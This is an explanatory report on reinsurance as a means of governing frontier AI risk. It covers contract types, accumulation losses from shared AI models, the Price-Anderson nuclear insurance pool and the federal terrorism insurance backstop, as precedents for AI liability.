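# Reinsurance as a Means of Governing Advanced AI Risk

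## How reinsurance works and how it can influence an AI developer

Reinsurance is insurance that insurance companies buy. An insurer collects premiums from its customers, promises to pay their losses, and pays a reinsurer to cover part of those losses. *Reinsurance* (2024), a briefing by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, calls the insurer that passes on risk the cedent. Reinsurers buy reinsurance too, which is called retrocession. Households and ordinary companies seldom deal with a reinsurer, but a reinsurer's willingness to share a risk often determines how much cover the insurer can offer and on what conditions.

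AI governance researchers have begun to study the reinsurance market because of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An accident with such a model might cause losses far larger than one insurer could pay. If a developer wants cover on that scale, or if the law requires it to hold some, reinsurers will have to take on part of the risk, and they can set conditions for doing so. Whether those conditions would change how a developer builds or releases a model depends on the contracts that connect the reinsurer to the developer.

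The insurance in question is mainly liability insurance, which pays the damages a policyholder legally owes to others, up to a limit stated in the policy. Suppose an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, sends a bank customer's savings to a fraudster. The customer may sue the bank, and the bank may sue the company that built the agent. The bank and the company can each hold a liability policy for their own share. Such claims can take a long time to settle. *IAA Risk Book Reinsurance* (Eves, 2023), a handbook chapter for the International Actuarial Association, gives the example of a surgeon who leaves a sponge in a patient. Symptoms may appear after ten years, a lawsuit after twenty and a settlement after thirty. Insurers and reinsurers can shorten that wait by agreeing on "claims-made" cover, which pays only for claims that arrive during the policy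 year, instead of cover for anything that happened in that year, whenever it is discovered.

### Why insurers buy reinsurance

Insurers buy reinsurance mainly to reduce the capital they need. The law requires them to hold enough to pay the claims they may face, which protects customers but also limits how much business an insurer can write, as PropertyCasualty360's *What is reinsurance and how does it work?* (2023) explains. An insurer that passes part of its liabilities to a reinsurer needs less capital and can sell more policies. Eves describes a regional insurer that can bear a once-in-a-century loss of $50m. When its portfolio reaches that limit, it has to turn away further customers, however profitable, unless a reinsurer agrees to take the losses above $50m.

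On average, an insurer loses money by buying reinsurance. An idealised example in the same chapter shows why it buys anyway. Without reinsurance, the insurer expects an underwriting profit of 24,996 and would lose 50,235 in a once-in-200-years bad year. With a contract that removes losses beyond 15,000, the expected profit drops to 16,270 and the bad-year loss to 15,000. The insurer gives up about a third of its expected profit but cuts its capital at risk by about 70%, so its expected return on that capital rises from 49.8% to 108.5%.

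Insurers also have lesser reasons to buy reinsurance. It steadies their earnings and reduces their need to raise expensive new capital just after a catastrophe, as The Institutes Griffith Insurance Education Foundation (2026) told US regulators. Reinsurers also see the results of many insurers, so an insurer entering an unfamiliar market can draw on their experience as well as their capacity. This may matter more than usual for AI, since few insurers have much experience with it.

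Reinsurance creates a new risk for the cedent. It still owes its customers the full amount if the reinsurer fails or disputes the claim, and it normally has to pay them before it collects from the reinsurer.

### The main types of contract

A treaty covers a whole class of an insurer's business, such as all the professional liability policies it writes in a year. The insurer and reinsurer agree on terms once, and the insurer can then cede every policy that fits those terms, including policies it has not sold yet. Facultative reinsurance covers one risk, which the reinsurer examines individually. Oil platforms and major construction sites are typical cases.

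Under a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of premiums and losses. For example, a reinsurer with a 35% share receives 35% of the premium and pays 35% of the losses (Reitz, 2012). The reinsurer usually returns part of its premium to the insurer as a ceding commission, because the insurer found and assessed the customers. Many quota shares add a profit commission, a refund that the insurer earns when claims are much lower than expected.

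In excess-of-loss reinsurance, the reinsurer pays the part of a loss above a set amount, called the attachment point, up to a limit. In the trade, "$70m xs $30m" means a layer that covers $70m of loss above the first $30m, which is the insurer's retention. An insurer can stack several layers and place each with a different reinsurer. To measure the loss, some contracts count each claim separately, some add up all the claims from one event, and stop-loss contracts add up all the claims in a year. Eves mentions a stop-loss of 20% above a loss ratio of 110%, under which the reinsurer pays the year's claims above 110% of premiums, up to a further 20% of premiums. Stop-loss contracts don't require anyone to decide which losses belong to the same event, which could be an advantage for AI.

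Reinsurers can also buy reinsurance, which is called retrocession. A reinsurer that has taken on too much of one risk cedes some of it to other reinsurers, by percentage or by layer.

### One loss, and ten losses from the same cause

In a hypothetical case, an insurer sells a company a liability policy with a limit of $200m. The insurer cedes 50% of the policy by quota share. On the half it keeps, it buys excess-of-loss cover of $70m above $30m per event. The company then causes harm through an AI system and owes $160m.

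The quota-share reinsurer pays half, $80m. Of the other $80m, the insurer pays the first $30m and the excess-of-loss reinsurer pays the remaining $50m. Even at the policy's full limit of $200m, the insurer would pay only $30m and the reinsurers would pay the other $170m.

Now suppose the insurer has sold this policy to ten companies that all run on the same AI model. A faulty update to the model causes each of them a $160m loss, for a total of $1.6bn. The quota-share reinsurer pays $800m if its contract has no cap per event. The other $800m counts as one event under the excess-of-loss contract, so that reinsurer pays only its limit of $70m.

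| Who pays | One loss of $160m | Ten such losses, one event |
|---|---|---|
| Quota-share reinsurer | $80m | $800m |
| Excess-of-loss reinsurer | $50m | $70m |
| Insurer | $30m | $730m |
| Total | $160m | $1,600m |

An insurer that checked its policies one at a time would have found a worst case of $30m on each. It would have found the $730m loss only by checking what the ten customers have in common. This is accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces losses on many policies at once. A cap on the quota share increases the insurer's loss. If the quota-share reinsurer had limited its payment to $300m per event, the insurer would have to pay $1.23bn.

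The insurer's share of the losses also depends on how the contract defines an "event". If the contract treated the ten losses as ten events, and restored the $70m limit after each, the insurer would keep $30m of each loss, or $300m in total. The definition therefore shifts $430m between the insurer and the reinsurer. Restoring a limit, called reinstatement, normally costs the insurer an extra premium, and contracts often fix how many times it can happen in a year. Insurers and reinsurers already argue over whether the losses from a wildfire or a storm come from one event or several. A flaw in an AI model looks harder to bound than a fire, because it might surface in different products over several months. Presumably for this reason, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers consider specifying in the policy when several AI losses count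 as one.

Their report was led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market growing, and written with contributors from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies. It estimates that over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). A defect at one provider is the simplest way to reach the $730m result. A technique for breaking safeguards could also work on every provider's models. A single appeal-court ruling could extend liability for AI harms and raise the expected cost of thousands of unrelated policies. Large numbers of agents from different companies could set each other off, as trading algorithms have done in stock-market crashes. However, most application developers keep a second provider's model in reserve, according to Trout and colleagues, and the companies rebuild much of the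 technology every few months, so an old flaw has less time to spread. Even so, insurers currently limit the risk by excluding the largest shared failures and keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars, well below the $200m in the example.

### What a layer of cover costs

For an excess-of-loss layer, the reinsurer's price has three parts:

premium = expected loss + expenses + cost of capital

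The expected loss is the average yearly payout. Expenses include the broker's fee, which can be large on this kind of contract. The cost of capital is the return shareholders want on the money the reinsurer must hold in case it has to pay. Prices are usually compared by the rate on line, which is the premium divided by the layer's limit.

Suppose a layer of $100m has a 1% chance each year of a total loss and no chance of a partial one. The expected loss is $1m a year. If the reinsurer must hold the full $100m and capital costs 8% a year, it needs another $8m. Leaving expenses aside, the layer costs $9m, a rate on line of 9% of the limit. If the reinsurer can support the same layer with $20m of capital, the capital costs $1.6m and the price falls to $2.6m. The risk to the insurer is the same in both cases. Eves says that for events expected once in 100 years, the margin for risk may be a multiple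 of the expected loss. Here it is eight times the expected loss at the higher price and 1.6 times at the lower.

Diversification explains the difference. If a reinsurer writes five such layers on unrelated perils, such as earthquakes in Japan and windstorms in Europe, the chance that two or more pay out in the same year is about 0.1%. The European solvency standard requires insurers to withstand a 1-in-200 year, which has a 0.5% chance of occurring. Two payouts in one year are less likely than that, so a fund of $100m is enough for all five layers, or $20m for each. If the five layers all cover failures of one AI model, a single failure triggers all of them. The reinsurer then needs $500m, and the price of each layer returns to $9m.

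Accumulation makes AI cover expensive even where nobody thinks an accident has become more likely. For the same reason, the first AI layer that a global reinsurer takes on alongside its earthquake and storm risks should be fairly cheap, and the price should rise as it adds more. A specialist that reinsured only AI would have to charge a high price from the start.

All of this assumes that someone knows the 1%. Where past losses are plentiful, reinsurers recalculate old claims at today's prices, work out how much of each would have fallen in the layer, and divide the total by the premiums the insurer collected. In a worked example from Eves, ten years of claims put 6,900 into a layer against premiums of 111,000, a "burning cost" of 6.22%. High layers rarely have such a record, so reinsurers simulate thousands of possible years, using separate models for the catastrophe, the damage and the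 insured part of the damage. Frontier AI has a thin loss record, and the systems change so quickly that last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's. The reinsurer will hold extra capital against that uncertainty and charge the insurer for it.

### From the reinsurer to the insurer

A reinsurer has no contract with the AI company, so it can influence the company only through its terms with the insurer. Abramovsky (2009), in *Reinsurance*, argued that private reinsurance contracts influence what insurers do, sometimes against the aims of the official regulator, and asked whether reinsurance should be called a "silent regulator".

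For *Reinsurance as Governance*, Mendoza (2014) asked insurers what reinsurers did in practice. He questioned senior officials at thirteen US risk pools, through which towns, counties and school districts insure one another, along with two officials of the pools' trade association and one reinsurance underwriter. He chose pools because most states barely regulate them, which makes the reinsurer's influence easier to isolate. The sample was small and recruited through referrals, Mendoza worked for a pool's administrator, and he warns that the results do not carry over directly to ordinary insurers. The results are still useful because the officials described specific demands that reinsurers made.

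A reinsurer's most basic source of influence is the capacity it provides. In the hypothetical case above, an insurer that can afford to lose $30m per event can sell a $200m policy only because reinsurers cover the rest. If they withdraw, the insurer has to reduce the policy to $30m or find the capital elsewhere. The more an insurance pool depends on its reinsurers, the more it has to do what they ask. An official in Texas told Mendoza that when a pool has a low retention, meaning it keeps little of each loss itself, the reinsurer can dictate claims handling, data collection and even the criteria for accepting members.

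Exclusions are a milder version of the same threat. When a reinsurer excludes a risk from a treaty, the insurer may still cover it alone, but most prefer to exclude it from their own policies too. A Maryland schools pool did this with an exposure its new reinsurer refused to cover. In Arizona, a reinsurer wanted to exclude high ropes courses, which some schools offered, but the pool resisted, promised extensive measures to reduce the danger, and kept the cover. Insurers have also started to exclude AI losses, and an AI developer with credible safeguards might hope to keep its cover in the same way.

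Reinsurers exert much of their influence by asking questions. After Hurricane Katrina and the other storms of 2005, they demanded details of each building's age and materials, where previously an address and a short description had been enough. After the tornadoes of 2011, they asked how many employees worked at each location, having realised that they did not know how many people one tornado could injure. This second question is about accumulation, and the equivalent for AI is which model each policyholder depends on and for what. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to track this across their portfolios and to press insurers to recognise certain safety standards, possibly as a minimum requirement for cover.

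Reinsurers use price and commission to reward insurers that choose their customers well. A profit commission, for example, gives the insurer a share of the profit when results are good. Reinsurers also hinted to the pools at what would lower the premium, such as excluding diving boards over five metres high or playground equipment on concrete. The reinsurance underwriter in the survey said that his company could raise or lower a pool's price by up to 15% depending on the pool's practices, and that some competitors could adjust theirs by up to 40%.

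Most reinsurers want to audit an insurer's underwriting and claims handling before they sign, the same underwriter said, and at the next visit the auditor first checks whether management acted on the previous recommendations. Trout and colleagues suggest that reinsurers encourage or require a structured technical investigation before the insurer settles a major AI claim. The investigation could show what went wrong inside the model or the product around it.

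### Where the reinsurer's influence weakens

Reinsurers price an excess-of-loss treaty on the insurer's whole book of business without assessing each policyholder's risk, so one careful company among several hundred barely affects the price. That company gains from its care only if the insurer notices it and passes on a discount. The insurer also typically reports only the claims it expects to pass some threshold, such as half the attachment point. In the invented case, the reinsurer would not hear about claims that cost the insurer less than $15m, including small incidents that might have revealed a flaw in a widely used model.

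Reinsurers also give up most of their say over claims. According to the law firm BatesCarey, the "follow the fortunes" or "follow the settlements" doctrine requires a reinsurer to accept an insurer's decision to pay if it was reasonable and made in good faith. Courts have applied this even to claims that the original policy, read strictly, did not cover. Without the doctrine, reinsurers could reopen every settlement, the same dispute would go through the courts again at each level, and insurers would hesitate to settle. Reinsurance is affordable because the reinsurer relies on the insurer's work instead of repeating it. In exchange, the insurer owes the reinsurer "utmost good faith", which PropertyCasualty360 (2017) describes as a higher duty than ordinary contract law imposes, requiring disclosure of every material fact. A reinsurer can therefore insist on knowing about an AI risk before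 it signs, but afterwards it must usually pay the claims the insurer accepts.

In the example, once a claim passes $60m, the insurer's cost stays at $30m whether it settles for $61m or $200m. The insurer therefore has little reason to fight an inflated claim, or to spend money beforehand on checking the customer's safety practices. The CLS Blue Sky Blog, a Columbia Law School publication, treats this as a major difficulty of catastrophe reinsurance. The usual remedy is to make the insurer keep a percentage of every layer.

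Reinsurers also demand less when reinsurance is plentiful and cheap, because they do not want to lose business. The underwriter Mendoza questioned said that reinsurers' demands had increasingly turned into requests during the long soft market before 2014.

These weaknesses matter most for the thousands of businesses that merely use AI. Frontier developers are few and very large, so they resemble the oil platform more than the small shop. A reinsurer could cover such a developer facultatively, examine it directly and set conditions. A developer might also insure itself through a captive, an insurer that it owns, and then buy reinsurance for the captive, which would leave no independent insurer between the reinsurer and the developer. Kornfeld and Holt (2006), in *Reinsurer Efforts to Avoid the 'Follow the Fortunes' Doctrine Should Be Rejected*, object on behalf of policyholders that some reinsurers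 of captives try to restrict their duty to follow and to claim rights that normally belong to direct insurers. That practice could be welcome to someone who wants reinsurers to supervise AI developers.

### From the insurer to the developer

The last link is the policy itself, which creates moral hazard, a weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. A higher policy limit can increase this effect. An insured developer will be safer than an uninsured one only if the insurer does enough to outweigh it.

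*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools an insurer has. It can leave part of each loss with the policyholder through a deductible. It can charge each policyholder according to its own risk, monitor what the policyholder does, offer safety advice, and refuse cover to companies that do not follow set practices. After a loss, it can investigate and decline to pay if the policyholder broke the policy's terms. Insurers have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. A frontier AI developer's premium might depend on tests of its model's dangerous capabilities, or its cover might lapse if it releases a model without an agreed outside audit. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he states that it did not fund the article. He grants that scholars disagree about how often insurers reduce harm on balance.

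The incentive problem that insurance could correct is largest when a developer is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could order. Imagine a developer with assets of $10bn and a 1% yearly chance of causing $100bn of harm. The expected harm is $1bn a year, but the developer can lose no more than its $10bn, so its own expected loss is $100m a year. A safety measure that costs $300m and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500m a year but the developer's expected loss by only $50m. A developer that considers only its own finances will not buy it.

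If the developer had to carry $100bn of cover, priced at the expected loss, the measure would cut its premium from $1bn to $500m and pay for itself. This works only if the insurer can see that the measure is in place and that it halves the risk. Otherwise the premium would not fall, and the cover would only create moral hazard. The developer also needs a reason to buy the cover. It would be unlikely to pay $1bn a year voluntarily to insure against damages of which it could pay only a tenth, which is the main argument for making such insurance compulsory. Because $100bn is far more than any one insurer could retain, reinsurers would have to take on part of the risk, and their capital charges would add to the premium.

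This influence depends on liability law, because a liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes. If no court would hold a developer responsible when a stranger uses its model to attack a hospital, the expected claims from such attacks are close to zero. The insurer then cannot offer a discount for safeguards against them, and neither it nor its reinsurer has a reason to ask whether those safeguards exist. Trout therefore takes liability without insurance as the baseline and asks what insurance adds. Unsettled law is also a problem, because insurers cannot price what the courts have yet to decide. The US market for general liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, which Trout and colleagues attribute partly to changes in legal doctrine that insurers had not foreseen.

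## Nuclear power: pooled insurance under the Price-Anderson Act

The US Congress settled the liability of nuclear power companies in 1957, a year before insurers issued their first policy to a reactor operator. It had opened the industry to private companies in 1954, but they hesitated because a major accident, though it seemed unlikely, could have led to claims far larger than any insurance they could buy. A utility would have had to pay the rest itself. Insurers had never offered another American industry more than $15m of cover, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors. The makers of reactors and components were also reluctant, because an injured person could sue them too.

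The Price-Anderson Act required nuclear operators to buy $60m of insurance cover, which insurers pooled their capacity to offer. In return, the federal government agreed to pay the next $500m, and the Act capped total liability for one accident at $560m, about $5bn in 2019 prices.

The Act also channels liability to the operator, so the operator's insurance pays no matter which company was at fault. The policy covers anyone who may have contributed to the accident, except the federal government. If a supplier's faulty valve caused a release of radiation, the operator's policy would pay the damages the supplier owed. Without this rule, every supplier would want its own policy, and insurers would offer less cover on each because one accident could trigger many of them. All other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so an insurer can find almost all its nuclear exposure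 in the nuclear policies it backs.

In 1966 Congress made claims easier to prove. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a radioactive release with severe consequences outside the plant, operators and insurers waive most of their legal defences. A claimant has to prove the injury, its cost and its link to the release, but not that anyone was careless.

### The layers of cover today

Private insurers now provide $500m of cover for each reactor site, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025). If an accident causes more damage than that, every operator of a large reactor pays a retrospective premium, charged after the accident, of up to about $158m per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, these premiums could raise about $15bn. A 5% surcharge can raise the maximum to $165.9m per reactor, bringing the total from both layers to about $16.3bn,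 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The $13bn given for retrospective premiums in some accounts is probably the 2020 figure of $12.9bn, rounded.

Congress introduced the retrospective premiums in 1975, and they gradually replaced the government's share. Each reactor then owed at most $5m. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the operators' $400m and the insurers' $160m added up to the old limit of $560m, and federal indemnity for large reactors effectively ended.

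For large reactors, the statute does not support the claim in some accounts that the government guarantees compensation above the $16.3bn. The Congressional Research Service, for example, writes that the NRC indemnifies reactor operators against awards above the limit. Under the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the NRC indemnifies licensees whose required cover is below $560m, such as operators of reactors under 100 megawatts. A large operator's liability stops at the cap. Congress has committed itself to review the accident and "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public fully and promptly. Once a court finds that damages may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. Congress would still have to approve the plan and find the money, possibly through a levy on reactor operators. The commitment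 fixes no sum in advance, and Arceneaux and colleagues state that it is neither an indemnity nor a guarantee.

If an operator cannot pay its retrospective premium on time, the NRC may pay it and then recover the money, for example through a lien on the plant and its revenues.

### A $5bn accident

If an accident at one site caused $5bn of damage, the site's policy would pay the first $500m. The operators of the 95 reactors would split the other $4.5bn equally, at $47.4m per reactor. The law limits payments to $24.7m per reactor a year, or about $2.3bn a year across all 95, so the operators would need nearly two years to pay. If victims needed the money sooner, the NRC could ask Congress to advance it or, with Congress's approval, borrow from the Treasury. The operators would repay the advance with interest.

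The operator that caused the accident would pay the same $47.4m per reactor as everyone else, about 1% of the $4.5bn. A company that ran ten reactors elsewhere without a fault would pay $474m.

A worse accident could exhaust both layers. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates from operators, who put the off-site costs of the most severe accident at their plants between $6bn and $56.8bn.

| Who pays | $5bn accident | $56.8bn accident |
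|---|---|---|
| Insurance pool | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| All reactor operators | $4.5bn | $15.8bn |
| Nobody, until Congress acts | $0 | $40.5bn |

The insurance market therefore carries only about 3% of the $16.3bn, and the operators insure one another for the rest. The cover that insurers provide has shrunk in real terms, from $60m in 1957 ($546m in 2019 prices) to $450m in 2019. The law requires operators to buy as much cover as the market will sell at a reasonable price, so the amount depends mainly on how much insurers are willing to supply. Six decades without a loss near the limit have not made insurers willing to supply more, so a good safety record may not bring AI developers much larger policies.

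No accident has yet triggered the retrospective premiums. The largest claims came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Claims and legal costs reached about $71m, all within the insurers' layer, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

Other countries require much less from private sources, with Germany requiring $2.8bn, Japan $1.1bn and China $48m, in 2019 dollars. Under an international treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, each member country sets up its own compensation system, and all members contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds a set amount. Those contributions would add only about $57m for an accident in the United States. By comparison, Japan's 2011 Fukushima disaster has caused more than $90bn of damage to the public, according to media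 reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, and the Japanese government had to intervene.

### How the insurers share the risk

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) issues all US nuclear liability policies. It is a joint underwriting association, a body through which insurers jointly cover a risk that the ordinary market refuses. It had 23 members in 2019. Each member takes a fixed share of every loss and owes nothing extra if another member defaults.

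In that year the members kept 66% of each policy. They ceded 27.1% to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) and 6.9% to other reinsurers around the world. NEIL is a mutual owned by the reactor operators, so the operators were collectively reinsuring more than a quarter of their own coverage. On a total loss of the $450m limit, the members would have paid $297m (about $13m each on average), NEIL $122m and the other reinsurers $31m.

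Reinsurers used to carry much more of the risk. In 1998 ANI's members ceded 68.9% of each policy. Later the pool had fewer and larger insurers, which grew comfortable with the risk and kept more of it. When ANI raised its limit by a fifth in 2017, its members kept the whole increase. Its remaining reinsurers include similar pools in other countries, which ANI also reinsures. An outside reinsurer with a few per cent of each policy has little power to demand safer plants, so any influence insurance has on nuclear safety must come mostly from ANI and NEIL.

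American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) employs engineers who inspect the plants, review incidents and recommend changes. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, the inspections protect the pool's members and reinsurers and supply information for setting premiums. They supplement inspections by the NRC and by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry regulates itself.

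Because there have been so few accidents, ANI's underwriters set premiums largely by judgement. They consider the reactor's type, use, size, location and containment, along with its operating record. Size and location usually matter most, and the operator can do little about either once the plant is built. The operator's conduct affects the price through an Engineering Rating Factor, a credit or surcharge based on how the reactor performs compared with the others ANI insures. The operating record includes radioactive releases, abnormal events and the plant's performance under NRC regulation. ANI's rating therefore partly repeats the regulator's, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right.

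A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1m in 2025, so a 20% credit would save it only $220,000 a year. ANI also puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve fund, holds it for ten years, and then refunds part of it. The refund depends on the claims record of the whole industry, so a careful operator gets back no larger a share of its money than a careless one. By 2018 ANI had returned $782m, or 62% of the reserve premiums it had collected from 1957 to 2008.

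ANI probably has more influence because operators need its cover. An operator must show financial protection to keep its licence. The law accepts self-insurance or other proof, but every commercial operator buys from ANI. NEIL has similar influence because operators depend on it for property insurance. The NRC requires $1.06bn of cover for stabilising and cleaning up each site, and only NEIL provides it. NEIL can also charge members up to ten times their annual premium after a large loss, but has never done so, according to the insurance rating agency AM Best.

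NEIL's members have to join INPO. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) describes a case in which a utility ignored warnings and INPO sent them to the utility's board and the NRC. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout treats the nuclear insurers and INPO as evidence that such private supervision works. They clearly can put pressure on a plant, but the NRC supervises the same plants, so the industry's record alone cannot show how much of the credit belongs to insurance.

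### What premiums imply about accidents

An insurer's prices do not necessarily show how dangerous it thinks a reactor is. A premium of $1.1m a year for $500m of cover would imply one total loss about every 455 years if it paid only for total losses. A study in 1981 inferred from the premiums of its time that a serious accident would happen once every 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is a reactor-year). The Rasmussen Report, the federal reactor safety study of 1975, had estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. More recently, Arceneaux and colleagues put the probability of core damage at 0.05 over ten years. If that refers to the whole US fleet, it is about one in 19,000 reactor-years, close to the Rasmussen estimate.

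A premium pays for more than expected accidents, so the fiftyfold gap doesn't necessarily mean that insurers, with their own money at risk, thought the engineers much too optimistic. ANI eventually refunded 70% of the premiums it collected for 2008. If it refunded the same proportion of today's $1.1m, the final cost would be $330,000, and the implied interval would rise to about 1,500 years. Insurers also charge for capital, which raised the price to nine times the expected loss in one example in the previous section. Applying that ratio to the $330,000 would lengthen the interval to about 13,600 years. ANI's premiums also pay for lawsuits by workers and neighbours who allege harm from routine releases, and allowing for these would lengthen the interval further.

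An insurer that fully accepted the engineers' estimate might therefore have charged about the same premium. Insurers' estimates of AI catastrophe risk would be just as hard to infer from their premiums, because those too would include a large charge for capital.

### Whether the cap makes operators less careful

Critics call the cap a subsidy. Operators do not have to insure the largest accidents, so nuclear power looks cheaper than it is and operators have less reason to prevent those accidents. The size of the subsidy depends heavily on the accident rate, which is disputed. In the worst case above, damage exceeds the cap by $40.5bn. If that happened once in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected uncovered cost would be $2m per reactor per year, about twice the insurance premium for a single-reactor site. If it happened once in 400 reactor-years, the expected cost would be $101m. Both figures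 are overestimates, because most serious accidents would cost far less than the worst case.

Supporters reply that the Act has secured compensation for victims at little cost to taxpayers, and that companies would not build reactors without it. Trout adds that bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay. If the law sets a cap well above a company's assets and requires the company to insure up to that cap, victims can recover more than they would under unlimited liability. Trout also thinks a very high cap would add little safety. For AI, he suggests that a cap far above about $200bn would mainly make developers do less, without making them more careful. But if the activity is very dangerous, the law may be right to encourage developers to do less of it.

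The bankruptcy argument holds for compensation, but it does not show that the operator will take more care. If a utility with $10bn in assets caused $16bn of damage with its only reactor, it would lose all $10bn under unlimited liability. Under Price-Anderson, it would owe at most $166m, because the pool would pay $500m and the other operators nearly all the rest. Victims would receive more, but the company at fault would pay far less. Insurance could restore the utility's incentive to take care if its premium reflected its own safety across the full $16.3bn. But ANI prices only the first $500m, and the retrospective premiums are the same for every reactor.

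Operators have two other reasons to be careful. They could lose their own plant in an accident and face a large cleanup bill. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973m, nearly 14 times the liability claims and legal costs. They also pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to support INPO and put pressure on careless operators. An AI developer that joined a similar scheme would also have a reason to put pressure on careless developers, but it would have much less of its own property at risk, because an accident its model caused elsewhere would usually leave its data centres unharmed.

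### How far the precedent applies to AI

Trout proposes similar rules for frontier AI developers. They would carry strict, exclusive and capped liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and would have to insure against it. He argues that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risk, and that a yearly premium would make them face a cost they would otherwise ignore. He also expects insurers to form a pool. A pool without rivals would not share competing insurers' reluctance to pay for safety research that other insurers can use for free.

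Nuclear power and advanced AI are alike in that a small number of companies could cause rare and enormous losses, which insurers have little past experience to price. But retrospective premiums become hard to collect when there are too few companies. Five developers would each have to pay about $3.2bn to raise the $15.8bn that the owners of 95 reactors can raise at $166m per reactor. Arceneaux and colleagues found that the operators they examined could afford between $20m and $50m per reactor per year, and that above $50m some might fail to pay. Any mutual of AI developers would face the same question of whether its members could pay, but for larger sums. A serious accident might also frighten customers and investors away from all the developers just when they had to pay. A model that had just caused a catastrophe would be poor security for unpaid premiums, whereas the NRC can take a lien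 on a power station that still sells electricity.

Nuclear accidents are also easier to define than AI accidents. ANI's policy covers harm from the hazardous properties of nuclear material at a particular site or on its way to or from it. Even so, causation can be hard to establish, as when people have sued over illnesses they attribute to low-level exposure decades earlier. For AI, Trout suggests defining the critical events by the size of the loss, the technical failure, the type of threat or the target, such as critical infrastructure. Each test can be hard to apply. The size of the loss may be unclear until years of claims have come in, and identifying a technical failure may require a long investigation of the model. If a criminal uses an AI agent to attack a hospital that neglected its software updates, the criminal, the hospital and the developer all contributed to the harm.

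Exclusive liability would spare victims from having to work out how to divide the blame, but it would relieve the companies that deploy AI of responsibility for the most serious accidents. Trout cites research finding that deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. That supports exclusive liability for highly autonomous agents, but the case is weaker for tools whose risks depend mainly on how a business sets them up and supervises them.

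ANI also benefits from a technology that changes slowly. Its underwriters have faced the same basic kind of risk for more than 63 years and can compare a reactor with others over a long operating history. Frontier developers replace their models so often that an inspection of one model could be out of date before the policy expired. A pool for AI would probably have to rate a developer's testing, security and release procedures, which change less often than its models.

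The political bargain would also be different. In 1957 companies were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on their liability, so Congress could demand compulsory insurance in return. AI developers have built and sold their models without one. In exchange for a cap, lawmakers would need to obtain something developers would otherwise resist, such as strict liability or regular inspections by the pool. They would also have to decide who pays while the private layers are still small. For reactors, the federal government filled that gap for 25 years, and some proposals for AI would give it a similar role as reinsurer.

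## Terrorism: reinsurers' withdrawal after 9/11 and the federal backstop

Congress arranged insurance for nuclear power before private reactors existed, but it acted on terrorism only after reinsurers had stopped covering the risk. The program it then created is the best-known American example of a backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private insurance covers.

### Cover before 2001, and how it disappeared

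Before September 2001, American commercial policies generally did not exclude terrorism. A policy that insured a company's offices against fire and explosion also covered bombings, and insurers made no separate charge for this. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers about $32.5bn at the time, or about $59bn in 2024 dollars according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office. Reinsurers paid about two-thirds of the loss. One plot had produced claims for buildings, aircraft, lost business and injured workers, which insurers had treated as largely separate risks.

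Reinsurers were able to react quickly because most of their treaties last a year and many renew on 1 January. Within four months of the attacks, a reinsurer could exclude terrorism from much of its business. An insurer usually had to file its own exclusion with state regulators first, and it carried the whole risk until they approved it. Most insurers then passed the exclusion on to their customers.

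Airlines lost cover sooner because their policies let insurers cancel liability cover for war and terrorism at seven days' notice. Insurers did so that same month, then offered a much smaller amount at a higher price. The federal government began to provide the cover because airlines could not operate without it. Builders had a slower problem, since lenders often refuse to finance a large building without terrorism insurance. Congress later wrote that the lack of cover "could seriously hamper ongoing and planned construction".

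Insurers could not exclude terrorism from workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work. State law requires those policies to cover terrorism and sets no limit on the payout. Some employers therefore lost their insurer. The Federal Insurance Office cites evidence that the attacks increased the share of employers in the residual market, where states assign those that no insurer will cover voluntarily.

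### How the federal program works

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, fourteen months after the attacks. Under the Act, insurers must offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on terms that do not differ materially from the rest of the policy. Insurers can set the price, subject to state law, and customers can decline the cover. Insurers may exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks where state law allows.

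The Treasury Secretary decides whether to certify an attack as terrorism. To qualify, it must be a violent or dangerous act by one or more individuals trying to coerce the American public or government. The attack must also have caused at least $5m of property and casualty insurance losses, and, with narrow exceptions, the damage must have occurred in the United States. The Treasury pays nothing until the industry's insured losses from certified attacks in that year pass the program trigger of $200m.

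Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its eligible premiums in the previous year. Above that, the Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays the rest. Once total losses for the year reach $100bn, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes any more. If an attack caused $150bn of insured losses, policyholders would recover about two-thirds of their claims on average.

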